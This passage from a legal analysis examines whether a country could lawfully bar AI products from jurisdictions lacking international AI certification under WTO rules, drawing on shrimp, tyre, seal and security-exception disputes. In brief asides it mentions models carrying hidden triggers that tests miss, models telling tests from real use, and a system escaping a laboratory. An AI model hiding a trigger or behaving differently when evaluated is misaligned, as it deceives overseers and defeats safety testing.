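B would propose product testing instead, as it would under the TBT Agreement. A can reply that testing a finished model shows only how it behaves on the tasks the testers chose. A model could contain a hidden trigger that no test includes, and some recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A test also reveals little about how the developer trained the model, or whether any regulator could order the developer to withdraw it after an accident.

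*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* supports this reply. Brazil already used some of the measures that the European Communities proposed. The Appellate Body treated these as complements to the ban, because replacing one part of a strategy with another would weaken the whole. If A already tests medical devices and relies on certificates to cover what the tests miss, it can argue that testing is not a substitute for certificates.

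B could then propose a test combined with an audit of the developer, including its training records and security, which A would find much harder to reject. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could itself monitor firms for countries that lack the staff to do so. If IAIO inspectors can check a laboratory in a certified country, A must explain why they could not check a willing laboratory in B. Trager and colleagues also think regulators could set some safety tests, such as whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, without much secret technical knowledge.

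A's best answer is that an auditor needs consent to visit, while a regulator can compel a firm to hand over records or stop work. B's government might also keep inspectors out, or developers might refuse to show them valuable training methods. These difficulties are serious for the most capable models, so A might persuade a panel that audits would not give it the protection it wants. B should win on this point for a small model that only reads scans, because the difficulties are not serious in that case.

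### The American ban on shrimp

Many sea turtles drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers. A turtle excluder device, an escape hatch in the net, lets most of them out. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to use the device or shorten their tows. In 1989 it passed a law, Section 609, that banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles. A country could get a certificate if its waters posed no threat to turtles, or if its turtle protection programme and rate of accidental capture were comparable to the American ones. At first the United States applied the law only to 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic. An American court then ordered the government to apply it worldwide by May 1996, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

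The law passed the first step because the Appellate Body found in 1998 that it related to conserving an exhaustible natural resource, an aim listed in Article XX(g). A would face a stricter standard, because the exceptions for life, health and morals require that a measure be necessary, while Article XX(g) requires only that it "relate to" its aim. The law was also narrower than A's ban. It allowed imports of farmed shrimp and shrimp caught by traditional methods even from uncertified countries, since neither harmed turtles.

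The United States lost under the chapeau, because of how it applied the law:

- Officials demanded essentially the same programme as the American one. In practice they checked only whether a country required the device, and ignored other ways of protecting turtles.
- They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used an approved device. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles, and took it as a sign that the United States cared more about changing other governments' policies.
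- The United States negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to do so with the four complainants before it barred their shrimp.
- The first 14 countries had three years to adapt and received more help with the technology. The others had four months, and India alone had about 47,000 mechanised nets.
- Applicants had no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal. A rejected country learned its fate by its absence from a published list.

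The United States kept the law but rewrote the guidelines. Under the new guidelines, officials accepted any programme "comparable in effectiveness" and took account of local conditions. If a country seemed likely to be denied certification, they told it why and what it could do about it. They also admitted shrimp caught with the device in uncertified countries. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme, and the WTO Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

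Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could bar imports. The Appellate Body disagreed, because any negotiating country could then block the measure by refusing to sign. The United States had to make comparable efforts to negotiate with each group of exporters, and it had done so by circulating a draft and supporting talks in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Under the ruling, it may keep the ban only as long as it continues such efforts.

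The revised scheme allowed imports of shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices from uncertified countries, but an American court had already held that the law did not permit them. The court had not ordered the government to stop these imports, so the Appellate Body judged the scheme as it then operated. A should therefore put any route for individual firms in uncertified countries in its statute, so that a domestic court could not remove it for lack of authority.

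### Dangers outside A's territory

The Appellate Body found that the United States had a sufficient connection to sea turtles because they migrate through American waters. It declined to decide whether Article XX(g) limits a country to protecting resources within its own jurisdiction. In *EC – Seal Products*, it again left open whether the exceptions have a territorial limit.

A has a good claim to such a connection if a model could harm people in A, whether they use it or someone else uses it against them. The connection is weaker if A objects to how B's police use AI on B's own citizens. A could then invoke its own public's moral objection to supporting the practice by buying the products. Shang and Du describe some sanctions this way, as protecting citizens from feeling that they are "abetters". This argument fits a surveillance system, or a device whose maker also supplies one, but not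 an unrelated device from the same country.

### Rules for a redesigned ban

A would have one advantage over the United States in 1996, when American agencies alone wrote the turtle standards and decided who met them. The Appellate Body counted this against the United States. Using an international body with broad membership would address much of that criticism, but A would still be responsible for a bad IAIO decision that its law made binding at the border, just as the United States was responsible for its own court's deadline.

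Several features of the 2023 proposal would need to change. Trager and colleagues would certify only countries in "full compliance" with standards that prescribe specific behaviour for national regulators. After *US – Shrimp*, A would need to accept a different but equally effective system, such as one that relies on strict liability and insurance instead of the licences the IAIO prefers. A can argue that B and C do not have "the same conditions", because only C supervises its developers. But A must prove the difference, which it could not do if B supervised its own developers effectively in another way.

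A would also have to admit products from developers in B that meet the standard themselves, just as the rule for shrimp admitted device-caught shrimp. This would also help A at the necessity stage, because B could no longer argue that A should have audited the firm. The developer would have to prove more than good test results, since A's case for the certificate rests on what tests cannot show.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might start the scheme and expand it later. The 2001 ruling allows an agreement with only some countries if the founders make comparable efforts to reach one with the rest before the ban begins. Each country should also get a similar period to adapt and similar technical help. The proposal already includes help for countries that want to build a regulator.

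Rejected countries and firms would need notice, reasons and an appeal, which could conflict with secrecy. Trager and colleagues consider letting the IAIO adopt a standard on a government's recommendation without the technical explanation, to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. An applicant that failed such a standard could hardly contest the decision. A could let a few cleared experts review the evidence, but if nobody outside the recommending government may see it, A should not use that standard to bar imports.

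Finally, A must avoid exemptions that have nothing to do with safety. Brazil's tyre ban was necessary but still failed the chapeau, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, and its courts had let in used tyres. The panel had thought that the exemption would matter only if it let in enough tyres to undermine the ban significantly, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*. Even a small exemption for an uncertified ally could therefore make A's ban fail the chapeau, and so could an exemption for A's own firms. The United States lost *US – Gambling* under the chapeau because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting also applied to domestic firms that took bets on horse races.

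*EC – Seal Products* shows that a worthy exemption can also fail. The Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban was necessary to protect public morals, but found that the exception for indigenous hunts did not satisfy the chapeau. Those hunts could cause the same suffering that had prompted the ban, and the exception's vague criteria could have let in products from hunts that were really commercial. The EU had also done less to help Canadian Inuit use the exception than to help hunters in Greenland. If A exempts poor countries or small developers from AI oversight, it should explain how the exemption fits with its safety aim, define it tightly and help all eligible countries or developers use it.

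### The four refusals under each version

| What A refuses | Blanket ban | Redesigned ban |
|---|---|---|
| Device made in B with B's model | Probably fails both steps: a test and audit would suffice, and a safe device has no way in | Probably passes if A admits devices whose developers meet the standard |
| Device made in C around B's model | Probably fails for the same reasons | Probably passes if C's manufacturer can rely on an audit of the model's developer |
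| B's model offered online | Might be necessary if the model is highly capable, but probably fails the chapeau | Good prospects for a highly capable model, weaker for one that only reads scans |
| Chip made in B | Almost certainly fails, because keeping the chip out does little to make AI safer | Still likely to fail, unless A can link the chip itself to a danger |

The redesign does little to justify barring the chip, because the chip's manufacturer may train no models at all. A could not learn from an audit of the factory how B's laboratories use other chips, and A could buy the chip and run it in a supervised data centre. A would do better to drop chips from the ban or to defend barring them on security grounds.

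For the other three refusals, the redesign makes the ban easier to defend but reduces the pressure it puts on governments. Trager and colleagues rely on the threat of lost markets to make governments join. Under a blanket ban, every AI exporter in B has a reason to lobby for a certificate, and the careful ones may be the most persuasive. Once firms can qualify on their own, they have less reason to press their government, and B can leave its other laboratories unsupervised while its best firms keep selling to A. Some pressure would remain, because a national certificate would spare firms the cost of separate audits. A could charge for those audits, but if it made them slow or expensive to restore the pressure, B could argue that firms had no real chance to qualify.

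## The security exceptions, waivers and enforcement

Country A's best defence for refusing the chip may be the security exceptions, GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis. These have no chapeau, and a government relying on them need not show that a milder measure would have failed. But they apply in only a few circumstances, most of which involve war, weapons or military supply.

### What the exceptions cover

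GATT Article XXI(b) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action:

- relates to nuclear materials (subparagraph i);
- relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment (subparagraph ii); or
- comes "in time of war or other emergency in international relations" (subparagraph iii).

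Article XXI(c) separately covers action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter for keeping international peace. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints the GATT and GATS security exceptions side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the military category in the GATS concerns services that provision a military establishment, and the GATS requires a member using the exception to inform the WTO's services council.

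Article XXI opens with the words "Nothing in this Agreement", where "this Agreement" means the GATT. The TBT Agreement has no matching clause, so if A's rule on medical devices breached the TBT Agreement, A might be unable to invoke Article XXI.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency

No panel interpreted Article XXI until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs and that the panel therefore had nothing to review.

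The dispute was over how much the words "which it considers" let a country decide for itself. It might decide only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or even whether one of the listed circumstances exists. In the WTO's *Russia* (2019) report, the panel rejected the widest reading because the list would then limit nothing. It found support in the drafting history, where an American negotiator warned in 1947 that a broad exception would let countries adopt measures "which really have a commercial purpose".

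A panel therefore decides for itself whether there is an emergency in international relations. The 2019 panel defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves. Russia met this test because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions. The panel did not ask who had caused the conflict.

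Once a government has shown that an emergency exists, it has little left to prove. It decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and explain what they are. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific this explanation must be. The measure need only be a plausible way to protect those interests.

*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property* (2020) shows that a government can still fail at that last step. Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. It also accepted that keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could be part of a policy of ending all contact. But Saudi Arabia had also declined to prosecute a pirate service stealing the broadcaster's programmes, including some that belonged to companies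 outside Qatar. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that the panel saw no plausible link between this failure to prosecute and protecting Saudis from terrorism.

The United States lost five cases in 2022 because it could not show an emergency in international relations. Four concerned its extra duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. According to Raja (2022), in *Trade*, the Commerce Department had found that cheap imports and excess capacity abroad were weakening industries that the armed forces needed. According to Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the United States argued that the over-supply of steel was itself such an emergency, but the panels disagreed.

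In the fifth case, the United States required goods made in Hong Kong to carry the mark "China" after China imposed a national security law there in 2020. The panel held that an emergency means a breakdown in relations or something close to one. Chaisse and Olaoye, in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (2023), note that the panel had no evidence that any country had cut ties with Hong Kong, and that American tariffs on its goods had barely changed. They doubt that stronger evidence about human rights in Hong Kong would have saved the measure.

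### The American claim that members judge for themselves

The United States does not accept these rulings. USTR (2022) responded to the steel reports by repeating that WTO adjudicators cannot review national security measures, a position it said the United States had held for more than 70 years. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as "largely alone" in calling Article XXI(b) wholly self-judging, though Russia argued much the same in 2019.

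In December 2024 the Biden administration told other WTO members that litigating security matters drags the organization into "inherently political" debates, as Kanth (2024), in *WTO*, reported, but it also proposed a remedy for the injured country. IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) quotes the terms. The injured country would bring a "non-violation" claim, which alleges the loss of an expected benefit but not a breach of the rules. The other side would not contest the claim, an arbitrator would value the loss, and the injured country could withdraw tariff concessions worth the same amount. B could not have A's ban declared unlawful under this system, but it could withdraw concessions in response fairly quickly.

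The Trump administration's version leaves the remedy unclear. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions. Under it, each member would decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the offer of compensation still stands.

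If members adopted this interpretation without compensation, A could end B's case by citing Article XXI, and B could do the same if A challenged its retaliation. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) warns that the change would create "a zone of immunity for industrial policy". The 2019 panel kept some review for a related reason, which was that if a member only had to invoke the exception, its obligations would depend on its own will and other members could not rely on them.

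An authoritative interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of WTO members, and members may not use one to bypass the treaty's amendment rules. The 2019 panel surveyed decades of government statements on Article XXI and found no common understanding of it, so the American proposal looks unlikely to succeed.

### Weak oversight as an emergency

Under the existing rulings, A's ban does not fit subparagraph (iii). A and B may have embassies in each other's capitals and trade freely in everything except AI. If B supervises its developers poorly or has never applied for a certificate, that is the kind of political difference the 2019 panel said was not enough.

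A's best argument is that several governments racing to build highly capable AI models with little supervision have created general instability. A sufficiently capable model could help attackers shut down a power grid or design a pathogen, and the harm would cross borders. The labelling panel accepted that an emergency need not involve defence interests and can involve more than two countries.

That argument has some force, but a dangerous technology is not the same as a breakdown in relations between states. The IAIO's design also weakens the argument, because the plan gives countries time to adapt before the import ban starts. Following *US – Shrimp*, that delay helps to defend the ban under the general exceptions, but a state that gives B three years to pass a law can't easily claim that B's lack of one is an emergency. A permanent scheme is even harder to justify, because subparagraph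 (iii) covers only action taken while the emergency lasts.

A specific event could change this, such as B's government using a model to attack A's hospitals, or B refusing to help contain a system that had escaped from a laboratory there. If relations then collapsed, A could bar B's AI for as long as the crisis lasted. The plausibility test would probably let A include the scan-reading device, because a government under attack could reasonably distrust all medical software from the attacker. But A's defence would rest on the crisis, so it would be just as strong if B held an IAIO certificate.

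### Military supply and exports of chips

Subparagraph (ii) requires no emergency, so it looks more promising for advanced AI, which has obvious military uses. No panel has yet applied it. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, read it as containing a "purpose test", under which the government must prove that buyers want the goods for military use. They warn that this may be easy to prove, because a government can withhold sensitive information and panels defer to its judgment of what is necessary.

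Even a lenient purpose test would not help A much with imports. When a civilian hospital in A buys a device from B, or a university in A buys a chip, the sale supplies no army. A could argue that its purchases help pay for a factory that also supplies B's armed forces, but on that reasoning it could refuse almost anything from a country with a defence industry. The 2023 proposal also covers only civilian AI, which makes a military justification harder to believe.

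The security exception fits export bans better than import bans, since exported goods might reach the other country's army. If A stopped selling advanced chips to B, it would again need an exception, because GATT Article XI forbids bans on exports as well as imports, and Article I forbids discrimination between destinations.

American controls on chips for China raise this question. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology. China complained to the WTO that December. It argued that the American list covered about 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international agreements, and that the real aim was to preserve a technological lead. The United States answered that the matter was political and that the WTO could not review it. The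 case had not reached a panel when Jaffe analysed it.

Jaffe thinks the outcome would be close and that subparagraph (ii) is the stronger American defence, partly because the Chinese military has reportedly obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Jaffe draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are and whether there is military tension between the countries. An older precedent also favours the exporter. The GATT's members rejected Czechoslovakia's 1949 complaint about American export controls, which included the objection that almost anything could count as "war potential".

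Under Ikeda's test, A could defend refusing chips to a hostile B whose army was seeking them. A would struggle to defend refusing them to a peaceful B that had merely failed to staff its AI regulator, because a missing certificate is not evidence about who will use the chips. A licence that depended on the buyer and its safeguards would be easier to defend. A might also try the general exceptions for life and health. Export limits have an advantage over import bans there, because they directly limit what B's laboratories can train.

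Governments have continued to tighten these controls and bargain over them without a ruling. In December 2024 the United States added restrictions, and China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses. In September 2025 the United States extended its rules to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted list. It then agreed to pause that extension for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals.

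American restrictions on Chinese AI products work in a similar way. In early 2025 several federal agencies barred staff from using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government devices, but companies and the public could still use it. A rule on connected cars, issued that January, goes further by prohibiting the import and sale of cars with certain Chinese or Russian communications or automated-driving software, with the software ban starting in model year 2027. The rule can exclude a product because of one foreign component, just as A refuses the device that C builds around B's model.

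But the car rule targets China and Russia, which the United States regards as adversaries, and it would still apply to their developers if their governments passed good safety laws. The chip controls likewise concern rivalry with China. These measures show that large economies will restrict AI trade on security grounds, but they are weak precedents for a scheme that would treat an uncertified ally and an uncertified adversary alike.

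### A resolution of the UN Security Council

Article XXI(c) could cover A's whole ban if the UN Security Council required states to refuse AI from uncertified countries. The Council can impose binding duties on all states when it finds a threat to international peace. Under such a resolution, A would be acting on its Charter obligations, and a panel would mainly check whether the ban matched the resolution. The Charter also prevails over other treaties when obligations conflict.

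A resolution that merely praised the IAIO would not create an obligation, though it would help A argue that the danger was real and the aim widely shared. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a binding resolution. They include several of the countries most likely to build advanced AI, and none of those countries would vote to shut out its own products.

A might instead rely on Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Svetlicinii and Su note that some scholars have suggested Japan could justify export controls under it. The resolution requires states to control related technology, so A could perhaps put a model that helps design pathogens on its control list and restrict the model's export. But the resolution does not require A to refuse a medical device because of where its software comes from.

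### The waiver for conflict diamonds

The Kimberley Process is the closest earlier scheme to A's ban. Governments set it up to stop rebel groups from funding wars with rough diamonds. Participants certify each shipment, maintain domestic controls and refuse to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme.

To remove doubt about whether this was lawful, WTO members granted a waiver in May 2003. For participating members that had requested it, the waiver lifted the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, its ban on import and export prohibitions, and the Article XIII requirement that such restrictions treat countries alike. It covered only trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. Members have since renewed it for six years at a time.

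Under the WTO's founding agreement, a waiver requires "exceptional circumstances" and the support of three-quarters of the members, or about 125 governments. It must have an end date, and members review it annually if it lasts more than a year. In practice, members seek consensus first, so a single determined objector can usually delay a waiver.

The diamond waiver passed because few governments stood to lose from it. Most countries that mattered to the trade were joining the certification scheme, and hardly anyone wanted to defend diamonds that paid for civil wars. An AI waiver would cover a large and growing part of the economy, and B would have strong reasons to block it. The waiver would also have to cover obligations under the GATS and the TBT Agreement. The IAIO's founders could improve their chances by asking for a narrower waiver, perhaps one limited to the most capable models and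 the chips used to train them.

The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn argued that the diamond waiver may not have been needed, because the GATT and the TBT Agreement may already have excused the restrictions, especially once the Security Council had expressed support for the scheme. He worried that asking for a waiver implied that WTO law ranks above other treaties, and suggested that members could have issued an interpretation instead.

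The argument is of limited help to A. The diamond trade funded particular wars, while A would be excluding products that may be harmless. Pauwelyn also accepted that countries may agree to set aside WTO rules among themselves only if they leave other countries' rights intact, and A's ban would reduce B's rights.

### Aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and finance, where countries already put pressure on others that fail to meet common standards. But unlike AI, all three sectors have special treatment under the GATS.

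The difference is greatest in aviation. American officials assess whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards and restrict airlines from countries whose regulators do not. This is jurisdictional certification much as A would practise it. But the GATS annex on air transport excludes traffic rights (the rights to fly and carry passengers between countries) and services directly related to them. An airline's government therefore cannot use the GATS to challenge a refusal to let the airline land.

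Shipping is partly exempt from the most-favoured-nation rule. When talks on opening the sector failed in 1996, members suspended the rule for international shipping, port access and related services until they reached a deal, which they never did. The rule still applies where a member has made commitments on shipping in its schedule.

Finance is the best legal comparison, because it remains under the GATS. The agreement's annex on financial services allows measures "for prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or the stability of the financial system, as long as a government does not use them to avoid its commitments. The panel in *Argentina – Financial Services* looked for a rational link between the measure and its prudential aim and found that Argentina had not shown one, so even in finance a country cannot exclude foreign firms just by citing a risk.

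The three sectors are still useful evidence that governments can inspect one another's regulators and act on the results, but they do not show that A could lawfully copy the sanctions. Most of the examples also involve services, while the medical devices and the chip are goods, and the GATT has no similar carve-outs for goods. WTO members could write an annex for AI services, but amending the GATS would again require the cooperation of many governments that the ban might hurt.

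### What happens if A loses

If a panel rules against A and nobody appeals, WTO members adopt the report almost automatically. A then gets a reasonable period to change its law, often up to 15 months. If A does not change the law in that time, B may ask permission to suspend trade concessions to A, normally up to the value of the trade B is losing.

The right to retaliate may be worth little to a small country. After the United States failed to comply in *US – Gambling*, Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. Antigua's economy was too small for tariffs to hurt the United States much, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection of American intellectual property instead. If B were a large country, its retaliation could do far more damage. Whether B is large or small, A would not have to compensate it for sales lost before the deadline.

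A could also stop the process before that point by appealing a ruling against it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of its members. WTO countries cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the case would stay unresolved. The United States has appealed the steel rulings and, in January 2023, the labelling ruling. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* concludes that the steel appeals put those disputes on hold indefinitely.

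Some members have agreed not to block rulings against one another in this way. Under an interim arrangement that began in 2020, they send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result as binding. The European Union, China, Japan, Canada and Brazil take part, but the United States does not. If A were the EU and B were China, A would face a final ruling and possibly authorised retaliation, whereas if A were the United States, it could appeal and keep its ban.

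B might then retaliate without permission. The EU changed its law in 2021 so it could impose countermeasures on a country that blocks a case in this way. WTO rules forbid members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules, so B's retaliation could be unlawful too. But A could not easily get a final ruling against it either.

Reform is unlikely to settle this soon. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that the general reform talks are aimed at some outcome at a ministerial conference in 2028. The separate talks on dispute settlement had barely restarted. In September 2026 members agreed they needed to relearn the system's history, and in October the United States objected to the chair summarising what members had said.

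The gap in enforcement makes an unlawful ban easier to keep, but does not make it lawful. The gap would also divide the countries that adopt the ban. If certification required the ban, every certified country would commit the same breach, but those in the interim arrangement could face authorised retaliation, while a certified United States could put off any penalty by appealing. The members most committed to WTO rulings would therefore bear most of the legal risk and have the strongest reason to insist on a version they could defend.
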